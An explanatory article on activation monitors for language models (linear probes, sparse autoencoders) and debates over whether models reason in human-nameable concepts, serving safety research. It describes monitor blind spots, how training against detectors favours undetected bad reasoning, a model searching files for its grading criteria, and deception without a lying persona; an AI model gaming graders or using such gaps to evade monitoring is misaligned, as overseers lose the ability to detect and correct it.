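# Human-concept assumptions in interpretability-based monitoring of AI models

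## How monitors read a model's internals and where human concepts enter

A language model computes many intermediate numbers before it writes each word, and its developers can record them. An activation monitor is a detector that runs on those numbers and flags cases for blocking or review. One reason to use one is that a model's text may leave out what shaped it. Another is that it is cheaper than having a second model check the text. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out that checking every conversation with a second, comparably capable language model could double the cost. A small classifier adds almost nothing to the cost because it reuses numbers the first model has already computed.

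Developers now run these monitors in public products. Research by Kramár and colleagues informed detectors for cyberattack requests that Google DeepMind has deployed on Gemini. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which covers the model's testing and safeguards, describes a detector that screens the model's internal activity on all traffic and escalates whatever looks related to hacking. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation.

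People chose the categories that monitors usually look for, such as cyberattacks, deception, harmful intent and a model's awareness that someone is testing it. Researchers disagree about how much monitors could miss by looking only for things people can name. This depends partly on where the human concept enters a monitor's construction, which differs between the two main designs.

### Activations, features and superposition

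A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position, it computes a list of *d* numbers called an activation. In many of the open models that researchers study, *d* is a few thousand. An activation is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point.

Reading an activation one entry at a time mostly fails. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so no single description of them is correct. A widely held explanation is that the meaningful units are directions in the space, which need not line up with single entries. A feature is a property or pattern the model represents, whether or not people have a name for it. On this view, each feature has its own direction, and an activation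 is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. The best-known evidence came from early word representations, where taking the list of numbers for "king", subtracting the list for "man" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen".

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, split this picture into two hypotheses. The first, decomposability, is that activations break up into features whose meaning does not depend on the values of other features. The second, linearity, is that each feature corresponds to a direction. They consider both properties widespread in neural networks, though not obvious.

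They also had trouble defining "feature", which matters for monitoring. They considered defining it as the presence in the input of a concept that humans can understand. They rejected this because a system like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody yet understands, and that should count as a feature. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition doesn't depend on human concepts, though they admitted that it is slightly circular.

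A space of *d* dimensions has only *d* mutually perpendicular directions, and features on perpendicular directions do not disturb one another. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition, because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *d*. This causes interference, where an active feature makes other features with overlapping directions look slightly active too.

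Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each neighbour. The network can filter out noise of that size as long as few features are active at once.

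*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the same toy model and identifies an intermediate regime in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must overlap, but still leaves others unrepresented. It is uncertain how far these results apply to full-sized models, and Elhage and colleagues themselves called it very unclear what to generalise from networks this small.

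If the picture is roughly right, anyone building a monitor has to find directions. They can fit a single direction to examples of what the monitor should catch, or learn a large dictionary of directions and then work out what each one means.

### A single direction fitted to labelled examples

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one chosen property from activations. The basic recipe, as Kramár and colleagues set it out for cyberattack requests, goes like this:

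1. Collect prompts and label each one 1 (an attack) or 0 (harmless).
2. Run the model on every prompt and save the activations from one layer, usually near the middle.
3. Fit a list of *d* weights, *w*. The score of an activation *x* is *w·x*, which means multiplying each entry of *x* by the matching weight and adding up the results. A prompt has many tokens, so the probe averages their scores. It then adds a constant and squashes the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and the constant to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the number departs from the label.
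4. Choose a threshold on separate examples, trading false alarms against misses. Flag any new prompt whose score exceeds it.

The probe flags a single activation *x* when *w·x* exceeds a fixed threshold. Geometrically, *w* is a direction, and the probe measures how far *x* extends along it.

Probes built for production are more complex. Averaging over a long document makes a short attack hard to detect because most of the text is harmless, so Kramár and colleagues tried versions that score a document by its most suspicious token or short window. Some of their probes also apply a small nonlinear network before scoring. In all of these versions, the concept still comes from step 1.

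*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) clearly shows how much of the concept gets settled there. The researchers wanted to detect "high-stakes" conversations, which they defined as ones where a model's output could have substantial real-world consequences. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations, write realistic user messages for each, and score every message from 1 to 10 for stakes and for its own confidence. They discarded messages with a stakes score between 4 and 7 or a confidence below 8, as well as messages in which a word like "trivial" gave away the label. They fitted the probe to layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

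So the direction *w* encodes the difference between conversations GPT-4o labels clearly high-stakes and those it labels clearly low-stakes. The researchers compared subsets of the labels with their own judgements and found close agreement, which supports the labels on clear cases. But they applied the same filter to the real-world test data, so the published accuracy also covers only clear cases. Even on those, with the threshold set to flag only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, while the best language-model monitor they tried caught 55%. They recommend the probe as a first filter that takes little compute, which is also how Anthropic uses its cyber probe.

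A probe's output is one number about one question. Whatever else the activation contains, the probe discards.

### A dictionary learned first and labelled afterwards

The second design postpones the question of what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is a latent, and the hope is that each latent corresponds to one feature. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, give the standard form. With simpler letters, the SAE first encodes an activation *x* and then rebuilds it:

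*f*(*x*) = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

SAE(*x*) = *D f*(*x*) + *c*

The encoder matrix *E* turns the *d* numbers of the activation into *m* numbers, one per latent, with *m* much larger than *d*. The SAEs that Mallagundla and Patel used have 16,384 latents for each layer of a small Google model. The function σ sets most of the *m* numbers to zero. A JumpReLU SAE keeps a latent's value only if it exceeds that latent's own threshold, while a TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest values. The columns of *D* are the dictionary. To rebuild the activation, the SAE multiplies each active latent's column by that latent's value, adds the results together and adds a constant *c*.

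Training minimises a loss with two parts, which Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write in a general form:

loss = ‖*x* − SAE(*x*)‖² + *S*(*f*(*x*))

The first part is the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version, and the second is a penalty on using many latents. For JumpReLU, the penalty is a constant times the number of active latents. A larger constant leads to fewer active latents but a less accurate copy. TopK needs no penalty because it limits the number of active latents directly. Many of the SAEs that Engels and colleagues examined use 50 or 60 latents per token.

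The part that the SAE fails to rebuild, *x* − SAE(*x*), is the reconstruction error, and researchers call the activity that SAEs leave unexplained "dark matter". The usual measure of its size over a set of activations is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = Σ‖*x* − SAE(*x*)‖² ÷ Σ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²

Here *x̄* is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means the SAE reproduces the activations perfectly, which current SAEs do not do. An FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than using the average every time.

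An SAE is trained without labelled examples, and its loss has no term for deception or any other concept. This is much of its appeal to people who worry about what they might fail to anticipate. But a dictionary of 16,384 unlabelled directions can't be used as a monitor. A person or a language model has to look at the texts where each latent is active and write a short description of it, called a label. Someone then has to decide which labels to worry about.

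*SAFER* (2025) illustrates that second decision. It involves a reward model, a network that scores candidate responses during another model's training. The method compares latents on the responses that raters preferred with latents on the ones they rejected, and keeps the latents that differ most. GPT-4o then rates how relevant each is to safety, and only latents with the top rating, 5, count as safety-related.

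Anthropic used a larger monitor of this kind while training Claude Mythos Preview and described it in that model's April 2026 system card. The researchers listed concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, awareness of being evaluated and reward hacking (scoring well on a task by illegitimate means). An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts for the concepts and used them to find matching latents. The monitor then sampled the model's training transcripts and recorded each latent's highest value in each transcript. It flagged any transcript in which that value reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude models sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters and removed those where a latent had fired for a harmless reason, such as the model only reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying clusters that remained.

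In one episode the monitor caught, a latent labelled "strategic manipulation" became active while the model searched the file system for files on how its task would be scored. The model eventually found the grading criteria. Anthropic presents such episodes as case studies, and they are good evidence that the method can find behaviour worth investigating. But they don't show how many transcripts activated none of the latents on the list.

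Anthropic's researchers also added latents to their list after noticing them while investigating individual transcripts. This makes the method somewhat less dependent on foresight, because when they find something unexpected in one transcript, they can search the others for it. But a person still has to notice it and recognise what it is.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) points out that probes need labels from the start. SAEs do not, but researchers commonly judge them by whether people can coherently label what they find. Researchers then tend to treat a latent that nobody can describe as a defect of the dictionary. It might be one, or it might be a real feature that lacks a name, and a low interpretability score does not distinguish between the two.

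A hybrid method uses SAE latents but starts from labelled examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) pick out the latents whose average value differs most between the two labelled classes, then fit a probe to those latents instead of the raw activation. Such a monitor needs no descriptions of latents, but the dictionary must contain the target concept. Whether using latents this way helps is contested. Mallagundla and Patel cite guidance against using an SAE when the target is known in advance, but also a production system at the Japanese company Rakuten in which probes on SAE latents detected personal data better than other probes did.

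### The four assumptions

A monitor meant to catch dangerous reasoning relies on some combination of four assumptions: that a model's activity splits into separate features (decomposition), that the tool captures the features that matter (coverage), that people can name those features (naming), and that somebody named the dangerous ones in advance (foresight).

| Assumption | Linear probe | SAE with labelled latents |
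|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Only for its target, which must lie along one direction | Yes, for the whole activation |
| Coverage | No: it reads the activation directly, without a dictionary | Yes |
| Naming | Only for its target, well enough to sort examples | Yes, for every latent on the watch list |
| Foresight | Yes, before training | Yes, when someone chooses which labels to watch |

A probe makes fewer assumptions than an SAE monitor because it attempts less. It depends on getting one direction right, while an SAE monitor depends on getting thousands right, but someone browsing the SAE's labels may find a danger that was on nobody's list. The two methods also differ in when the people building the monitor need to anticipate a concept. Adding a concept to a probe-based system means collecting new examples and fitting a new probe, while adding one to an SAE monitor can be as simple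 as putting another latent on the list, provided that the latent exists.

These assumptions are hard to check directly. Kantamneni and colleagues note that there is no ground-truth list of the concepts a language model uses, so nobody can count how many an SAE's dictionary is missing. FVU is a substitute for that count, and a small worked example shows what it can and cannot reveal.

### An example in three dimensions

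Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, and an SAE's dictionary covers only the first two axes. The SAE reconstructs both (3, 4, 2) and (3, 4, −2) as (3, 4, 0), with the same latents active at the same strengths, so any monitor that uses only the latents gives the same reading for both. The squared error is 4 in each case, which is about 14% of the activation's squared length of 9 + 16 + 4 = 29.

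Now suppose the model runs a safety check when the third number is positive and skips it when the number is negative. The missing 14% contains everything that separates the two cases, so better labels for the first two axes would not help. The share of an activation that an SAE rebuilds puts no limit on how much of the model's behaviour it accounts for.

FVU also depends on which activations it is computed over. Over the eight activations (±3, ±4, ±2), the mean is zero and the FVU is 4/29, again about 14%. Over the original two alone, the mean is (3, 4, 0), only the third number varies, and the FVU is 1. A dictionary can therefore have a low FVU over a broad dataset while missing all the variation in a narrow subset of it.

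A probe with *w* = (0, 0, 1) reads only the third number, so it scores the two activations 2 and −2, and a threshold at 0 separates them. But training produces that *w* only if someone supplies examples labeled by whatever the third number tracks, which means that someone already suspected it mattered. A probe for a different concept that lies along the first axis has *w* = (1, 0, 0) and scores both activations 3, so it can't distinguish them.

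Suppose instead that the engineers enlarge the dictionary to cover the third axis too, which reduces the FVU to 0. The dictionary now has a latent that is active for (3, 4, −2) and inactive for (3, 4, 2). The monitor can use this latent only if somebody describes it correctly and sees the description as a reason for concern. If the texts where it is most active all happen to be legal contracts, its label will probably be about contracts, and it will stay off the watch list.

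Decomposition can also fail independently of these problems. Suppose the safety check in the eight-activation example depends on whether the first and third numbers have the same sign. The third number then means one thing when the first is positive and the opposite when it is negative, which decomposability rules out. No choice of *w* and threshold classifies all eight cases correctly, though a probe with a nonlinear layer could learn the rule from labelled examples. The enlarged SAE would still reconstruct all eight activations perfectly, but none of its latents would track the safety check.

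## The case that what matters inside a model can be named

The safety check in the three-number example used an axis that nobody had described. A defender of monitors built on human concepts can accept the arithmetic and still doubt that real language models work that way. An arbitrary axis need not match any human concept, but a language model learns its features from text that people wrote, mostly about things people notice and care about.

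In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of human writing. *The Persona Selection Model*, a 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Human writing is full of such situations, so a feature for one person misleading another would improve predictions in many documents. In post-training, developers train the model further on conversations with users and reinforce answers that are helpful and accurate by human standards, which also favors tracking human categories.

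This is a good argument that models represent familiar concepts such as deception, but a weaker one that they represent little else of importance. A monitor with a fixed list of concepts relies on the second claim. To support it, we would need some reason why a learner's concepts tend to match people's.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), proposed a reason that doesn't depend on human text. He argued that in most systems, nearly all of the detail has no effect on anything far away. A short summary captures the information that does matter at a distance, and these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use. A wide variety of learners should therefore arrive at roughly the same concepts. For example, an engineer predicting how a tank of gas will affect a machine needs to know the temperature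 and pressure but not the position of each molecule. A neural network with limited capacity would likewise do better to learn the summary than the detail.

The hypothesis is more plausible for some concepts than for others. In the discussion under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter thought it more likely to hold for "trees" than for "justice", which probably depends on human social instincts and the accidents of evolution. Deception and harmful intent seem closer to "justice". But the same commenter noted that a concept can become natural once influential agents use it, because it then helps predict what they do, and Wentworth agreed. For a model that learns only from human writing, human social concepts are as much a part of the world as trees are.

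### When one learner's concepts translate into another's

Wentworth and David Lorell later turned part of this idea into a theorem in *Natural Latents* (2025). They imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the observations with their own hidden variables, which statisticians call latents. These are unrelated to the entries in an SAE's dictionary, which are also called latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her hidden variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever ones he uses.

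The answer combines two conditions. The first, mediation, is that Λ accounts for everything that links the two parts:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

Once Alice knows Λ, learning *X*₁ tells her nothing more about *X*₂. The second, redundancy, is that either part is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

In practice this holds only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by how many bits of uncertainty about Λ remain after seeing one part. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip.

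A natural latent is a variable that can be worked out from any one part of a system and that, once known, leaves the parts independent of each other. Temperature is a natural latent for two well-separated chunks of gas at equilibrium, because either chunk is enough to determine it and, given the temperature, the molecular details of one chunk provide no information about those of the other.

The core of the proof is that Bob's variable must determine Alice's if his satisfies mediation and hers satisfies redundancy. Mediation means that everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common passes through Bob's variable, and redundancy means that Alice's variable is something they have in common. Alice therefore has her guarantee whenever her variable is a natural latent, provided that Bob's satisfies mediation. Her variable must be a natural latent for the guarantee to hold, because Bob could use either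 *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his hidden variable, and each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must then be a function of *X*₁ alone and also of *X*₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The worked example uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Suppose Bob's hidden variable is the bias, and Alice's is which side came up more often in the first run. Bob's variable satisfies mediation exactly, because once he knows the bias, the first run doesn't help him predict the second. The second run nearly always has the same majority as the first, except when the bias is close to one half, so knowing the second run leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable. The theorem limits the translation error to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, here 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12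 bits. Bob can therefore almost always work out the first run's majority from the bias alone.

Alice can't do the same for Bob. Coins that land heads 60% and 90% of the time both produce a majority of heads, and her variable fails mediation because, even when its value is known, a first run with 900 heads still predicts about 900 in the second. For two long runs of rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias to be approximately a natural latent, since each run gives nearly the same estimate of it. The same reasoning applies to the coin's bias, which therefore works better than Alice's variable.

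In monitoring, people take Alice's place and the model takes Bob's. If a human concept is a natural latent over things that both predict, the model's variables determine it, however strange they look. This is encouraging for probes, although the theorem does not guarantee that the function from those variables to the concept is linear or easy to find. The model's variables may also contain any amount of extra information that people have no concept for.

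The guarantee also depends on demanding assumptions. The two learners must divide the world into parts in the same way, and a natural latent must exist, which it often does not. The learners must also make the same predictions, so the guarantee does not hold wherever a model predicts something better than people can.

Two agents whose predictions nearly match may still have different natural latents, as Wentworth and Lorell showed in an earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024). In their example, Alice is almost certain that a channel copies a million-bit message perfectly, while Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated to its input. Each allows about one chance in a quadrillion that the other is right. By a standard measure of the distance between two sets of predictions, they are only about 50 bits apart, yet Alice's natural latent is the whole message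 and Bob's is empty. A later addition to the post describes a way to choose latents that limits the mismatch, though the limit gets looser as the number of variables grows. One commenter doubted that a model's training data and human experience differ in this way. That doubt seems fair, since Alice and Bob disagree completely about how the channel behaves, but it doesn't settle how close two sets of predictions must be for their latents to match.

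Wentworth and Lorell proved their result for idealised Bayesian learners and tested no trained networks. Whether any trained network meets the conditions is unknown.

### Evidence that separately trained models converge

A few early studies, mostly in computer vision, also compared networks directly and found that stronger models had more similar representations than weaker ones, which a 2021 paper named the "Anna Karenina scenario" after Tolstoy's line about happy families (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In 2024 Huh and colleagues extended the idea across different kinds of data with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable.

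They gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to a vision model and the images' captions to a language model. One of their measures counts how many of each image-caption pair's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. This overlap increased with the language model's capability. So did centered kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure that compares the similarities between all the items at once.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of this came from the measurements. CKA gives a positive score even for unrelated activations, and that score grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items, so wider models look more alike. Deeper models also tend to score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues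 repeatedly shuffled the items so that images and captions no longer matched, recomputed the best score each time, and set a threshold *τ* that about 5% of those scores exceed. A real score *s* above the threshold becomes (*s* − *τ*) ÷ (1 − *τ*), and anything lower becomes zero.

After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 across 204 pairs of vision and language models, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

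Later work in 2026 disputes both halves of that conclusion. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) looked for neighbours among about a million items and found a much weaker link with capability. The overlap was only about 1%, which is well above chance but which the paper describes as partial, coarse agreement. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute at least part of the drop to the test itself, since the ten nearest neighbours among a million items are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. They also argue that correcting a best match over layers can remove a real global trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85, but the trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

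*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between models beyond local neighbourhoods. The paper links all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, and finds that stronger models share more of the links. The agreement weakened when the link lengths also had to match. But Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local result.

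Capable models seem to increasingly agree on which things are alike, at least coarsely, which makes it less likely that every model has a private scheme. But these studies compare models with one another, not with human concepts, and the models learned from pictures people took and text people wrote.

A LessWrong post, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), explains such agreement by analogy with sharks and dolphins, which evolved similar bodies because they faced similar pressures. Learners with similar data and pressures converge, and they may diverge when either changes. Image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but a barely perceptible change to the picture can make a classifier confidently label it a toaster. When Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once, people could understand the changes that fooled the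 classifiers. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and reusing the white as snow. The match with human concepts therefore depended partly on the network's design. A monitor that works on ordinary examples of deception could likewise fail on activity that training has pushed away from those examples.

### The assistant as a character

The persona selection model is more directly relevant to the behaviour that monitors are meant to catch. On this account, pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, people can describe the Assistant's dispositions in roughly the terms they would use for a person.

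Training a model to write insecure code when nobody asked for it can also make the model express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by suggesting that the same sort of character might do both, though the two behaviors otherwise have little in common. In their account, the broader effect disappears when the training prompts ask for insecure code because writing it on request isn't a sign of bad character.

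Evidence from inside models also supports this. SAEs trained on a model before post-training usually still work afterwards, which suggests that most features survive. Marks and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues (2025), who found a "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o that became more active after training on data such as insecure code. The latent is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text. Strengthening it makes the model behave worse, and suppressing it makes the model behave better.

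If the account is right, dangerous behaviour would come from traits that people can name in advance, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Researchers could use examples from human writing to find the matching directions in the model, and the traits would probably be active while they were influencing it. Marks and colleagues therefore think it may be productive to monitor a list of traits that researchers have chosen, as Anthropic does.

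They also give reasons for caution. Features carried over from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features learned later. If so, researchers would mostly find evidence for the account because it comes from the features they can interpret most easily. Also, not everything an assistant does has to come from a character. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who knows and lies, or it could switch, for those questions only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and whose denial is honest. In the second case, the system would deceive its users without any character lying, and a probe trained on lying characters might detect nothing.

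### Convergence on a concept that people lack

The main objection to these arguments is that different learners may agree on concepts that people don't share. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two independently trained models could converge on the same distinction while humans still had no adequate way to describe it. A commenter under Wentworth's 2021 post had made a similar point with the number zero. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero, though it now seems natural, and people today may likewise lack concepts that an advanced AI invents.

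Wentworth concedes much of this in his reply in that discussion. He wrote that two minds that share a natural abstraction can be sure they are referring to the same thing, but that not all minds use all abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may never use the concept of snow. The studies of convergence can't settle the matter either, because two models that shared a concept unknown to people would also score as similar.

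Defenders can best reply with the narrower claim that a monitor needs names only for whatever drives dangerous behaviour, not for everything in a model. If that behaviour comes from human-like characters, people already have the names. The J-space experiments, on internal representations that a model can put into words, test this narrower claim more directly. People can also learn new concepts, as they learned the concept of zero, but for a monitor to catch a behaviour, they must learn the relevant concept before the behaviour occurs.

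How long the narrower claim will hold depends on how models are trained. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character. They suggest this could happen if developers train models on data far from human experience, such as genomic data, or train them to run hundreds of factories directly. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they did not find that their account became a worse guide to behaviour, but they think it could plausibly become much less useful.

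## The case that models may reason in concepts humans lack

Chris Olah suggested that models' concepts would stay familiar to humans only up to a certain level of capability, as Evan Hubinger reported in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Very simple models, such as a linear regression with a few coefficients, are easy to understand. Olah thought larger models were harder to understand because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. In his view, models gain that capacity as they improve further, and their concepts become clearer. His evidence was that he found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected the trend to continue until models reached roughly human performance, after which their concepts would still be crisp but "quite alien".

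In the discussion below the post, Olah called the summary accurate and clarified what he meant by alien. He guessed that the Go program AlphaGo had abstractions that human players neither had nor anticipated. He added that this is true even of ordinary image classifiers until someone spends a long time studying them, and that studying them had taught him a lot about the features that distinguish dog breeds. He expected alien abstractions to be extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them, but to take more and more effort to understand. On this account, how alien an abstraction is depends on how much effort it takes to understand, and Hubinger thought that an overseer more capable than an unaided human might be able to keep up that effort.

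Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, doubted the evidence for the clearer half of the curve. One way to find out what a neuron responds to is to search for the image that activates it most, but a wide enough search produces bizarre pictures that don't look like anything. Filan took this as a sign that researchers did not understand what the neurons represented. He also noted that a concept can be simple for its owner but hard for an outsider to recover, as neuroscientists find when they study human brains. His doubts also weaken the prediction about alien concepts, because researchers who misread a weak model's concepts would have trouble noticing when a stronger model's concepts became unfamiliar.

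Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that an AI's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use. He thought this was very likely already true of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so its thoughts would translate poorly into human ones even if someone could see past the numbers. He also answered the argument that models learn human concepts from human text. Words, he argued, trace only the surface of human thought, and no dataset contains the processes underneath. A system powerful enough to work out what people will write would do so through processes of its own.

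The essay offers no measurements, and researchers have since found many recognisable features in larger models, such as the "toxic persona" latent in GPT-4o. These findings count against the sweeping form of the claim, but less against a weaker form, in which the recognisable features are the ones researchers know how to find. Yudkowsky also described how training could make more of a model's thinking unfamiliar. If developers train a model against a detector of bad thoughts, they select partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that the detector misses.

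### Near matches and missing words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines conceptualise the world differently. They picture human and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. They count whatever general pattern lay behind AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, a move that surprised expert players, among the concepts that only machines have.

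Hewitt and colleagues also expect the concepts that humans and models seem to share to differ on close inspection. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activity correlated well with whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways. They argue that familiar names encourage researchers to see what they hoped to see. For monitoring, a concept that partly matches a human one may be a more immediate problem than a wholly alien one. If a model's distinction agrees with human ideas of deception on the examples people labelled but not elsewhere, a probe fitted to those examples will look accurate until it is applied to cases where the two differ.

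The paper argues that larger models will not close the gap by themselves. The gap may have seemed to narrow while machines were approaching human performance, but on this argument it will widen again, because people by definition don't yet know how to do what a superhuman system does. The argument resembles Olah's curve, and it has a weak step, because a system can outperform people without having any new concepts, as a pocket calculator does. Pierucci and colleagues therefore treat capability and unfamiliar concepts separately. They cite OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, which came with a version for the proof checker Lean. A model had gone beyond what mathematicians could do, but people could still check the result. They ask whether later discoveries will also come in a form that people can check.

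### What remains after the human concepts

*Xeno-Interpretability*, the paper by Pierucci and colleagues, makes the most developed case that some of a model's concepts have no human counterpart. The authors set aside systems that are merely more capable than people, systems with goals people don't share, and ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can understand on hearing them. All of these can involve only human concepts. Their own claim is that a model may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They define three sets for any particular model:

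- *M* contains all the distinctions that the model represents and uses.
- *H* is the part of *M* that people can adequately relate to human concepts.
- *X* is the remainder, *M* \ *H*. Its members are "xeno-representations".

*H* leaves out human concepts that the model lacks, unlike the human set in the picture Hewitt and colleagues use. *M* includes a distinction only if the model represents it, which requires some internal structure that reliably tracks a regularity across contexts and takes part in the computation. Defining a property is not enough, because any collection of internal states defines one.

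The paper's most useful step is to separate locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers can identify a representation by specifying where it is, measuring when it is active, and recording how the output changes when they alter it. Interpreting it means describing, in human concepts, what distinction it encodes, and they might fail at that even after doing all the rest. Similarly, researchers have charted the structure of sperm whale calls in detail, including their rhythm and tempo, without knowing what much of it is for. Pierucci and colleagues build on this separation to propose criteria for testing candidate representations in language models.

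A concept humans lack must be more than a new combination of familiar ideas. Anyone who knows what a woman and a fish are can understand what a mermaid is, for example. Pierucci and colleagues describe a hypothetical feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes a computer program's result. A person might call this "violated expectation", but the model might be tracking a more specific relation that the phrase only approximates. The other examples in their catalogue of possible xeno-representations are also hypothetical.

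One reason to think *X* may have members is that a network's architecture doesn't rule them out. Mathematicians have proved that several kinds of networks, including the transformers behind language models, can approximate very broad classes of functions, and the theorems don't require those functions to be understandable to people. Any restriction to human concepts would therefore have to come from training. Pierucci and colleagues accept that training on human text should produce a large *H*, but they see no equivalent reason for every useful intermediate step to belong to it. This argument shows only that *X* could have members.

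They also describe a kind of training that might add to *X*. When developers reward several agents for succeeding together, the agents gain from sending whatever signals their partners can use, even if people can't read them. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, Kottur and colleagues found that agents could develop codes that worked almost perfectly but that people could barely interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela found that agents starting with human language drifted away from it when the reward depended only on the task. Ohmer and colleagues found that such a code can also reshape how the agents represent what they perceive. This is better evidence than the theorems because it involves trained systems. But a code that is hard to read may still express familiar concepts, and the experiments don't show whether the agents made distinctions that people lack.

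### Why tools seeded with human labels find human concepts

If models have concepts that humans lack, it seems odd that interpretability researchers keep finding familiar ones, such as refusal, sentiment and location. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people have seen no sign of extraterrestrial life in such a large universe. They argue that the findings are a biased sample, because researchers mostly search with human labels or favour results they can label.

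Researchers could find mostly features that match human concepts even if a model had just as many that don't. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has 1,000 of each, and that researchers' tools find 90% of the familiar features but only 1% of the unfamiliar ones. The researchers would report 900 familiar features and 10 unfamiliar ones, so about 99% of their findings would be familiar. If the model had only 100 unfamiliar features, they would report 900 and 1, which is almost the same result at 99.9%. To estimate the number of unfamiliar features, researchers would need to know what fraction of them the tools find, and that fraction is unknown.

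This is a good reason not to treat the many successes of interpretability as evidence that *X* is empty. But it gives no reason to think that *X* is large, since a model with no unfamiliar features would also produce only familiar findings.

### Does counting show that some distinctions are indescribable?

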